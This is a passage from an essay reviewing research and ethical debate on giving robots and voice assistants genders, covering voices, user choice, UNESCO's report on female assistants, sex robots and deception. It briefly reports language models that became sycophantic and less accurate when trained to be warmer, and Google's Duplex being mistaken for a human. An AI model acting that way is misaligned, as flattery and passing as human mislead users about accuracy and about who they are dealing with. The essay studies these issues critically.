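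There is better evidence that a gender-ambiguous voice makes people less likely to assign a gender to a machine. De Cet describes an experiment by Torre and colleagues with robots whose bodies and jobs were stereotypically masculine or feminine. Participants gendered robots with an ambiguous voice less, and did not trust the robots less or find them more uncanny.

De Cet also had 180 people listen to a robot and draw what they imagined. When the voice was feminine or masculine, every drawing matched its gender, while most drawings after the ambiguous voice were neutral or mixed. Some people still drew a male robot when its job, guiding tourists, was neutral. In a follow-up, people built a robot from ready-made parts. Those who had heard the ambiguous voice chose fewer gendered parts overall, but they chose masculine torsos more often than those who had heard the feminine voice.

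An androgynous voice can also lead people to rely more on other cues, such as a robot's job, when judging its gender. In the videos for *Designing Robot Identity*, voice had by far the strongest effect on perceived gender. After allowing for the other factors, it accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in how feminine the medical robot seemed and about 35 per cent for the hotel robot. When the voice was androgynous, a work uniform made the medical robot seem more masculine and less feminine, and made the hotel robot seem less masculine. These effects were fairly small, but they appeared when the researchers combined the masculine and feminine versions of each uniform.

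So if the hospital gives its robot an ambiguous voice and a uniform, patients may assign it a gender based on whether it looks more like a doctor or a receptionist. The designers would have removed a bodily cue, but patients would still be relying on job stereotypes.

In the same videos, robots with mismatched voices and clothes seemed no less warm or competent, and no more discomforting, than robots whose cues matched. This gives little support to designers who avoid mixed cues because they worry that a deep voice from a feminine body will unsettle people. The comparison left out the androgynous voice and the unclothed robot, so it used fewer than half of the participants and could have missed a small effect.

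### Who an ambiguous voice is for

Researchers often recommend ambiguous voices as a way to include non-binary people. Danielescu and colleagues developed one such voice, Sam, revising it in response to comments from non-binary and transgender people. They then tested it on 1,010 people, about a tenth of whom did not identify exclusively as male or female. De Cet and colleagues report that listeners in general liked Sam less than masculine and feminine voices, but non-binary listeners responded to it more positively, particularly when judging its trustworthiness and intelligence.

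A later study by De Cet and colleagues found the opposite. They played six ambiguous voices, including Sam, to 74 women, 74 men and 74 non-binary people. Women and men rated the voices similarly. Non-binary listeners found them less trustworthy, appealing, comfortable and humanlike than the other groups did, and felt more aversion to them.

De Cet suggests that the word "ambiguous" may have put non-binary listeners off by implying that their identities are vague. The researchers told half of the participants beforehand that the voices were ambiguous, and this made non-binary listeners slightly more critical. But non-binary participants who hadn't been told were also more critical than women and men, so the word can't be the whole explanation. De Cet regrets that the researchers didn't ask participants to explain their ratings.

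Another possible explanation is that non-binary people are less keen on artificial characters in general, in which case their low ratings of ambiguous voices may have little to do with ambiguity. In the experiment with faces by Reina and colleagues, non-binary participants rated every kind of face lower than women and men did. They averaged 2.77 on a seven-point scale of willingness to interact, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men. They showed no preference for the neutral faces, although the researchers had expected one.

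Both voice studies could also be right. Non-binary listeners could be more open than others to having Sam as a choice and still be disappointed by the six voices that De Cet and colleagues played. Either way, a hospital shouldn't assume that an ambiguous voice will make non-binary patients feel welcome. De Cet now distinguishes between getting people to gender a machine less and representing a particular group. An ambiguous voice may help with the first aim, but representing a group requires working with its members. When De Cet asked non-binary people to describe synthetic voices built from recordings of non-binary speakers, they used words such as "nonbinary" and "any gender" instead of "ambiguous".

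### Letting users choose

A designer who lets users choose a machine's gender still decides what the options are and which one users get if they choose nothing. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, describe how this became a problem for an AI agent that helps run live and hybrid events. The team had given the agent a male voice and presentation. A faculty member involved in the project then asked whether the team could also offer a female voice.

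The two agents would have had the same personality and behaviour, so an event organiser could choose between them only by which gender they would rather hear in that role. Brennan and Cheong warn that the setting could become "a referendum on gender". Users might also think they were choosing between personalities, since people readily infer traits such as competence from a voice.

They proposed making any second agent a separate character with its own personality, so that people could choose between agents that actually behave differently. But if the designers make the female character warmer and more deferential, they build the stereotype into its conduct as well as its voice. Brennan and Cheong also cite research in which training language models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A stereotypically warm female agent could therefore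 give worse answers than the male one.

To check for this, they suggest giving a standard set of 15 prompts to two versions of an agent whose instructions differ only in a single gender cue. Researchers can score the answers on scales such as collaborative to authoritative and verbose to concise. If the scores change, the cue has altered the agent's behaviour and not only how people perceive it. This test would take few resources because it requires no human participants. The event agent comes from their own design work, though, and they did not test how organisers or audiences would respond to either solution.

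Switching the hospital robot between Clara's voice and Daniel's would change a cue about bodies but not how the robot behaves. Patients who wanted a brisker receptionist could only guess which voice sounded brisk. The designers could instead offer several voices that differ in pitch, pace and accent, without labelling them male or female, and let people choose short or detailed answers separately.

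In *Navigating Gender Sensitivity in Robot Design*, Weiss, Zauchner and colleagues reached a similar recommendation while developing an assistive robot for people over 60. They ran workshops in which older people tried three commercial devices. Participants rarely talked about gender directly, but it came up in what they said about the devices' voices, names and tasks, and many thought of gender as binary. The researchers decided to offer several voices, including a gender-neutral one, and a choice of names and tasks. They also found that manufacturers had often gendered a robot before selling it, which limits what a later team can change.

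Letting users choose the voice suits a device that one person uses at home for years. It suits a robot at a hospital reception desk less well, because hundreds of patients may use it in a day and few will want to adjust its voice while others are queuing. Most would hear the default, so the hospital would still have to choose one of the other options. And if nearly everyone who did choose picked the female voice, the robot would still fit the stereotype.

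### Making the machine less humanlike

The ABOT results suggest that machines seem less gender-neutral as they become more humanlike, so a more drastic way to try to make a machine neutral is to remove its human features altogether. The hospital could replace its humanoid with a screen on a stand, or with a small wheeled robot that leads patients to the right department. According to *Designing Robot Identity*, people are also more likely to see animal-like robots as having no gender.

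A less humanlike body may weaken the effect of a gendered voice too. Reina and colleagues describe an experiment in which giving the robot NAO a male, female or neutral voice made no significant difference to people's attitudes towards it. The researchers who ran it thought NAO might not look human enough for people to form gendered expectations. But the null result could have other causes, and they did not compare NAO with a more humanlike robot.

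Speech limits how far this option can go. Listeners in the voice study for *Designing Robot Identity* heard all the voices as gendered, which the researchers attribute to the voices speaking a human language. They suggest that chirps, beeps and buzzes might escape gendering, but these sounds can't tell a patient that the clinic has moved to the third floor. The machine could show directions on its screen and speak only when a patient asked it to, which would reduce the problem for most people. Its job would still suggest a gender to some patients, and one who expects a woman at the reception desk may call even a kiosk "she".

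Removing human features also has effects unrelated to gender. De Cet describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which people felt safer with robots that had natural-sounding voices than with robots that had mechanical ones. People were also more likely to follow the natural-sounding robots' advice, even when it was wrong. A more mechanical robot receptionist might therefore reassure patients less, but patients might also be quicker to question it when it sends them to the wrong ward.

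## The ethics of gendering machines

A company that can give its machine a female voice, a male voice or neither has to decide which it ought to choose. Critics argue that gendered machines reinforce stereotypes, objectify people, deceive or manipulate users, and make it unclear who is to blame for the results. These objections concern harm to people, not to machines. They became widely known through a dispute about voice assistants.

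### UNESCO's report on female voice assistants

In 2017, while the MeToo movement was drawing attention to sexual harassment, several journalists tested how Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana responded to insults and sexual requests. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) reports that the assistants tended to give coy and submissive replies. In 2018, more than 150,000 people signed a petition asking for Siri and Alexa to object to harassment.

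UNESCO took up the complaint in May 2019, in a report mainly about closing the gender gap in digital skills. It produced the report with the German government and the EQUALS Skills Coalition, an alliance that encourages women and girls to work in technology. The title, *I'd Blush if I Could*, was Siri's answer to a sexist insult. By April 2019, Apple had changed the answer to "I don't know how to respond to that", but EQUALS's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019) describes Siri as just as submissive as when it was released in 2011.

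UNESCO argued that obedient assistants with young women's voices present women as docile helpers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*. Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* also lists the concern that the assistants set an example of accepting harassment. TechCentral quotes the complaint that the assistants responded to abuse with "catch-me-if-you-can flirtation" and seemed to tolerate sexual advances from men more than from women.

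UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports that UNESCO blamed the shortage of women in the teams that build such products. Companies usually defend the default female voice by saying that most people prefer a woman's voice, and *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (Blakemore, 2024) gives the same explanation. Both explanations could be true, but customers' preferences explain only the choice of voice, not why someone wrote a flirtatious answer to an insult.

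The companies changed the replies first. Mobile Magazine's *Female mobile voice assistants* reports that the Brookings Institution tested the assistants again in 2020 and found them less passive. Some now scold abusive users. However, Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* reported in 2026 that many developers still rely on stock evasive replies, such as having the assistant pretend it didn't understand the question.

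The default voices have changed less. Siri's had been female in 17 of 21 languages, including American English. In March 2021 Apple announced that new users would choose a voice when setting up the device, a change Abercrombie and colleagues trace to a UNESCO recommendation. Google tried assigning voices at random, and Borau's *Why are Artificial Intelligence (AI) robots and voices almost all women?* (2021) suggests giving every user a male or female voice with equal probability. UNESCO had also asked companies to explore genderless voices, but three years later Mobile Magazine found the industry still hesitant. Lai-Tze Fan, who analysed hundreds of Alexa's voice functions, says in the University of Waterloo's *Is Alexa sexist?* that male voices have been less popular with users who can switch.

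### Whether gendered machines change beliefs about people

UNESCO's argument is partly a prediction. It assumes that users treat a female-voiced machine somewhat as they would treat a woman, that the habits they form carry over to real women, and that women are worse off as a result. The experiments on stereotypes and cooperation provide some support for the first assumption, but researchers have only recently begun to test the second.

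Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, tested whether using a gendered assistant affects which people someone later chooses to work with. Participants in their online game looked for valuable cards among 35. They could search themselves, which cost part of their winnings but could reveal the best card, or leave the search to a free assistant that would find only the second-best. In the experiment on this question, 637 people played ten rounds with a virtual assistant called "Jennifer", "Charles" or just "Virtual Assistant", which succeeded in either 60 or 80 per cent of its searches. They then chose Mary, Elizabeth, Thomas or Richard as their human assistant for ten more rounds, knowing that all four succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

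More than 60 per cent of participants chose a woman, whichever virtual assistant they had used. Yang and colleagues found only limited carry-over from the assistant to this choice, mainly among women who had used the less successful Charles and were then less likely to choose a man. They found no significant carry-over among male participants. UNESCO had instead worried that female machines that serve people well would make users expect service from women.

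Charles was also only slightly disappointing. A participant who searched alone using the best strategy would earn an average of 19 tokens a round, compared with 18.4 from the less successful assistant and 21.2 from the better one. Each token was worth ten cents, so relying on the worse assistant cost about six cents a round. Participants did rate the better assistants as more helpful, but a machine that caused real trouble might leave a stronger impression.

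An earlier experiment by the same team seems to show a much larger effect. Participants used a better and a worse virtual assistant in a short card game, in random order, then took a timed test of whether they associated women or men with pleasant words. When the assistants had female names, starting with the better one raised the chance of associating women with pleasant words by 46 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to believe after such a short game. The paper reports a standard error of 1.6 points, but a comparison of two equal groups totaling 127 people, the number in this experiment, would normally have one of at least 6. The effect was almost as large, 42 points, when the assistants had no gender, which the researchers attribute to people's experience of female assistants elsewhere.

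*Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, tested a situation closer to the one UNESCO described. In the experiment, 202 people planned a trip with a male or female voice agent that was either highly sycophantic (eager to agree and please) or less so. Neither the agent's gender nor its sycophancy affected how strongly participants endorsed gender stereotypes, on either a direct or an implicit measure. Contrary to the prediction, participants found the male agent warmer.

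Only about 50 of the 202 people would have talked to a sycophantic female agent. An experiment comparing two groups of 50 will miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation more often than not. Feuer reasonably concludes only that one brief conversation is unlikely to reinforce stereotypes.

*Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) reports two online experiments, with 140 and 397 people, on whether a male, female or ambiguous voice brings gender stereotypes to mind. The results were mixed, with signs of small effects. Even a clear effect would not have shown that these voices change people's beliefs, because a stereotype can come to mind briefly and leave those beliefs unchanged.

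These experiments give little reason to think that a short encounter with a gendered machine changes how people see women or men. They are much weaker evidence about a child who grows up giving orders to a female voice every day. In the experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, people tended to exploit AI partners labelled female and distrust those labelled male. This doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns the habits people bring to machines rather than how using machines changes those habits. Even a very small effect could matter socially if hundreds of millions of people use the product.

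Much of the public concern is about people insulting machines rather than giving them orders. Live Science cites one study in which up to half of exchanges with machines were abusive and another in which 10 to 44 per cent were. In a 2023 experiment, 18 per cent of interactions with a female-bodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10 per cent for a male-bodied one. Lima and Morisseau doubt that anyone knows how often people abuse machines in everyday life, because Apple, Amazon and Google don't release users' conversations and researchers mostly study exchanges they have set up themselves.

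It is also unclear what the insults mean. De Angeli and Brahnam found in 2008 that people insulted the chatbot Jabberwacky more often and more aggressively than people insult one another, and concluded that users knew their words were harmless. Strait and colleagues found in 2018 that people who abused robots were also more abusive on Twitter. They thought this was because some people are more antisocial than others towards both humans and machines, not because abuse of robots carries over to people. Lima and Morisseau compare the issue with violent video games, where later research largely revised early fears about players' behaviour.

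They take abuse more seriously when other people can hear it. In a 2013 study by Ford and colleagues, men with hostile attitudes to women became more likely to defend existing gender roles after hearing sexist jokes. If a man swears at a female-voiced speaker in front of his children, they may well take the words to be about women.

Abercrombie and colleagues note that people named Alexa have reported sexist abuse and harassment because they share a name with Amazon's assistant. Identifying this harm doesn't require a theory about users' beliefs, and Amazon could have avoided it by inventing a name.

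### Whether stereotyping is wrong in itself

One objection to gendered machines would remain even if experiments showed that they never change anyone's beliefs. If a hospital bought nursing robots that all seem female and surgical robots that all seem male, some people would object that the hospital appears to endorse the idea that women assist and men take charge. Similarly, if an employer put up a mural in which the only women were typists, its female staff could reasonably feel insulted whether or not the mural had changed anyone's opinion.

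The best reply is that stereotyping usually wrongs a particular person, because it ignores what that person is like. A nursing robot has no talent for surgery that people might overlook because of its voice. If a hospital wrongs anyone by giving the robot a female voice, it must be women in general, and whether it wrongs them depends on what the design expresses about them.

A company that chose a female voice because listeners found it clear expressed very little about women. A flirtatious answer to a sexist insult is harder to defend, because a writer had to imagine how an assistant with a woman's voice should respond to abuse and made it sound pleased. If the attitude a design expresses is what matters, Apple did more good by rewriting Siri's replies than by removing its default voice.

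Companies' separate design choices can together convey a message that none of them intended. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* estimates that Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant together had 92.4 per cent of the American market for smartphone assistants, and all four had traditionally sounded female. One assistant with a woman's voice could be a matter of taste, but when nearly all of them have one, the pattern begins to suggest that women should be the ones taking orders.

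### Sex robots and objectification

To objectify someone is to treat them as a thing. Critics argue that gendered robots do this because people think of robots as mindless bodies built to serve. If a robot represents a woman, its design suggests that women are also mindless and meant to serve. This worry is greater for women than for men because people have so often portrayed women as mere bodies or as naturally servile.

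The objectification argument is harder to make for ordinary chatbots. *The most human bot* (Borau et al., 2021) reports five online studies with more than 3,000 people, in which making a bot female made it seem more human and made people more willing to accept it. These participants associated women with being human, which is almost the opposite of seeing them as things. Borau still objects that companies use women's humanity to make their products acceptable. Advertisers do something similar when they put a smiling woman beside a car.

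Sex robots are a stronger case because their makers design sexed anatomy as well as a feminine voice and name. *Automating Sexual Injustice* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes life-sized figures with silicone skin that simulate arousal and give verbal praise. Companies such as RealDollX let buyers customise the body and personality. The prominent critic Kathleen Richardson argues that the design of these robots equates femininity with sexual service and constant availability. She thinks it objectifies women and encourages men to expect the same submissiveness from real women.

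Sinziana Gutiu argues that if a user can cancel a sex robot's refusal with a voice command, the refusal means nothing, and the user learns to see refusal as a temporary obstacle. Gutiu calls this the "roboticization of consent". Other critics warn that regular use of a submissive machine could make people more callous and entitled. Defenders such as David Levy and Neil McArthur reply that sex robots could give people pleasure and teach them sexual skills that would improve their relationships.

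Bhardwaj disputes the claim about education, using Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers. One form is testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads others to give someone's word too little credit. Bhardwaj argues that manufacturers commit this injustice against women when they base a robot's responses on pornography. The robots typically simulate orgasm in response to penetration or on command, although research and women's own accounts indicate that most women need other stimulation.

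Fricker's other form of epistemic injustice is hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts they need to understand an experience. Bhardwaj argues that sex robots contribute to this by presenting consent as a setting on a machine instead of something that partners communicate. The robots also tend to be white, thin and able-bodied, so they offer no way of understanding the sexual lives of many other people.

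Bhardwaj makes one complaint about sex and another about gender. A robot with the wrong physical responses misrepresents sex because it gives false information about female bodies. Making a robot always available misrepresents gender, since this conveys a view of what women should do for men. A manufacturer could correct the physiology completely without addressing the second complaint, because the robot could still be always available.

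Manufacturers could answer that they are selling a fantasy, not making claims about anatomy, just as action films don't discredit real drivers by inventing impossible car chases. This is a reasonable defence of a toy, but anyone who also promotes sex robots as education can't use it. Bhardwaj's evidence concerns how the robots behave rather than what their owners come to believe. She proposes a suitable test of the effect on users, which is to measure their knowledge of female physiology before and after they use a robot and compare them with a control group.

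She also wants robots to make some refusals that no command can override. This would directly answer part of Gutiu's complaint. A robot that agrees only after the right conversation might teach users patience and attention, or it might teach them that they can get consent by finding the right words.

A broader reply is that objectification isn't always wrong. An artist drawing a life model concentrates on the shape of the body, and people sometimes want a lover to desire them physically. But the model and the person desired can consent and later withdraw consent, while the women a sex robot represents haven't consented at all. However, the robot's owner isn't treating any particular woman as an object unless the robot is a copy of her. The objection therefore has to rest on harmful effects or on what the robot expresses about women, as the objection to stereotypes does.

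People see one another as male or female all day, and merely doing so is not objectifying. The fact that users perceive a machine as female is therefore not enough, on its own, to accuse its designer of objectifying women. The designer can be criticized for the other features that accompany the machine's gender. Letting the owner switch off the machine's ability to refuse, for example, is much worse than giving it a pleasant voice to read the weather forecast.

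### Deception and manipulation

The simplest form of the deception argument is that designers lead users to believe a machine is female when it isn't. Whether that belief is false depends on which account of sex is correct. If sex requires reproductive biology, designers who present a robot as female misrepresent it. If a recognisably female body is enough, a robot with female anatomy is female, and its designers haven't misled anyone about its sex. A smart speaker with a female voice would still not be female on this account, because it only sounds as though it has such a body.

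If a machine has a gender whenever people treat it as having one, users who treat a smart speaker as feminine can't be wrong about its gender, though they can be wrong about its sex. The charge of deception is therefore stronger when a design suggests a sex than when it suggests only a gender.

Borau (2025) argues in *Deception, Discrimination, and Objectification* that even virtual agents can display sexed cues, such as faces, bodies and voices, as well as gendered ones, such as names, pronouns and hairstyles. She objects to companies tying an artificial gender to an artificial sex. In her view, this deceives people and limits how women see themselves by binding their identities to a particular kind of face, body or voice.

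Deception usually requires someone to acquire a false belief, and there is little evidence that users of voice assistants do. Participants in the early experiments by Nass and colleagues knew they were using computers but still applied stereotypes to them. Google's Duplex is a clearer case of deception. Some people reportedly mistook this voice system for a human, a far more important error than being wrong about its gender, and so didn't know a machine was recording them.

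Apple and Amazon deny that their assistants have a gender, but both gave them voices that most listeners take for a woman's. Either the denials or the voices are misleading, depending on whether a woman's voice is enough to give a machine a gender.

Manipulation is a more serious charge because it doesn't depend on a false belief. A designer can exploit a machine's gender even if the machine really has one. In the Boston museum experiment, men were more likely to give money to a robot with a female voice. A museum that chose the voice for this reason would influence visitors in a way few would notice or approve of. One rough test is whether the designer would be willing to tell users the reason for the choice. Designers could say they chose a voice because patients found it easy to understand, but not that they chose it because men give it more money.

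The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in 2016 that nobody should gender robots. Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2020), by Andra Keay of the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, sets out his reasoning and replies to it. Winfield started from a principle of the British research council EPSRC, that robots are manufactured objects and that nobody should use the illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users. He argued that gender cues can manipulate people emotionally, and that they make a robot seem more human than it is, which leads people to expect more than it can deliver. He also argued that gendered robots in stereotyped jobs make sexism look normal.

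Keay shares these concerns but thinks Winfield underestimates the problem. The principle treats vulnerable users as a special group, mainly the young and the old, when almost everyone responds socially to machines. Even a robot designed without gender cues may end up gendered, because people tend to see such robots as male.

Keay claims that everybody responds to even neutral robots in a gendered way, but gender cues may still make a difference. People rated the least humanlike robots in the study by Roesler and colleagues as close to neutral, and most users called Google Assistant "it". Keay's own example, Savioke's hotel delivery robot Relay, also suggests a partial solution. Relay is a box on wheels that beeps instead of talking. Savioke had found that people expected a talking robot to answer questions and be more capable, so the beeps also addressed Winfield's worry about promising too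 much.

Winfield's rule works better in a weaker form. Designers can't promise that nobody will gender their robot, but they can avoid using gender cues to exploit people, and they can test how users perceive the robot before selling it.

### Who is responsible

If users gender a machine that its designers left plain, it is hard to say who is responsible. For example, a hotel may put a female-voiced robot at its reception desk. A software company supplied the voice, and the robot's designers kept it as the default. Guests call the robot "she" without thinking, in a culture that associated women with reception work before they were born. Each party can hold the others responsible, and it seems unfair to blame guests for an automatic response or designers for one they tried to prevent.

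But people can still be responsible for parts of an outcome that has many causes. One way to identify them is to ask who could have foreseen a particular problem and changed it. A user who insults Siri is responsible for the insult, but Apple is responsible for Siri's reply, which it wrote and later rewrote. Apple also controls which voices it offers and whether one of them is the default. Nobody in particular created the association between women and secretarial work, but a company that uses it to sell a product is responsible for that use.

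Robots with bodies need more care in advance. Keay points out that a manufacturer can change a voice through an update but can't easily change a robot's shape after it leaves the factory, and that companies are unlikely to recall robots for anything except physical danger. Much of the responsibility therefore falls on those who approve the design before production and on the businesses that decide whether to buy it. Keay urges the public to ask companies not to deploy robots that reinforce stereotypes.

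Keay, however, sees a financial incentive to exploit gender stereotypes, and none for most companies to remove them. This is also a problem for UNESCO's explanation, because a team with more women might well have noticed that Siri's reply was offensive but would still be under pressure to keep a voice that customers preferred. Lima and Morisseau warn that companies that only make their assistants more assertive can present themselves as feminist without changing how they exclude women or who holds power in the industry.

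### Using stereotypes, subverting them or avoiding gender

Given these arguments, designers can use gender stereotypes when this benefits the user, build machines that go against the stereotypes, or try to keep gender out altogether. The first approach can help users. One of the women in Lahore who used the chatbot about menstrual health began to ask personal questions only after she had concluded that it was female. If a developer had removed the feminine verbs on principle, this woman might have gone without answers.

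*Gender Bias and Conversational Agents* (Fossa and Sucameli, 2022) compares four ethical positions on gender cues. One permits cues as long as they don't spread a discriminatory view of women and men. Another holds that designers should actively use cues to reduce bias. The first would allow the feminine chatbot in Lahore. Under the second, its designers should also consider how its gender could reduce bias, for instance by presenting a woman's voice as an authority on medicine. Hipólito and colleagues are closer to the second position. They think robots both reflect and influence who has power in a society, so designers who follow existing norms are not being neutral.

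The disagreement goes back to a question in political philosophy about how a just society would treat sex and gender. Some people think both are unjust restrictions, and that a just society wouldn't classify anyone by either. Others think bodily differences between the sexes matter for justice, and that some institutions should always take account of them. Philosophers call the study of a fully just society ideal theory, while non-ideal theory is the study of what justice requires in an unjust society, such as one with widespread sexism.

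Suppose a care home buys a robot to help residents wash, and a female resident asks for one with a woman's voice. People who think that sex should matter for bodily privacy may support her right to a female nurse, but it isn't obvious that the same right covers a robot. If the right is meant to spare her from being undressed in front of a man, a robot with any voice satisfies it, because a robot has no sex. The voice matters a great deal, though, if the right is meant to help her feel at ease.

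People who hope for a society without gender can disagree about how to get there. They would probably all regret the resident's preference, but one might still give her the voice she wants, because a frightened person in a care home shouldn't have to give up comfort for the sake of social reform. Another might refuse to offer gendered voices at all, arguing that each one helps to keep the classification going. A third might think that ignoring gender in a sexist society just leaves men as the default, and so build conspicuously female robot engineers until nobody finds them surprising.

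Evidence can help with that disagreement. If gendered machines have no lasting effect on beliefs about people, neither refusing the resident's request nor the female engineers would achieve much. But that evidence can't show whether a society without gender is worth hoping for.

*Speculative Design of Equitable Robotics* (Axelsson, 2025) considers robots that express queer identities. One might support young people exploring their identity, and another might explain queer identities to straight and cisgender people so that queer people don't always have to. Axelsson argues that if designers leave robots as they are, the robots will keep repeating conventional ideas about gender and sexuality. But she also warns that companies could use queer robots as marketing, that writers and designers could include them as a token gesture, and that presenting a machine as transgender or non-binary could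 dehumanise the people it is meant to represent.

A person who wants to abolish gender could welcome a non-binary robot as a step towards dropping gender categories. Axelsson hopes some of these robots would be a way to celebrate queer identities, which makes sense only if those identities are worth keeping. That person and Axelsson could agree to build the same robot but disagree about whether people should eventually stop noticing its gender.
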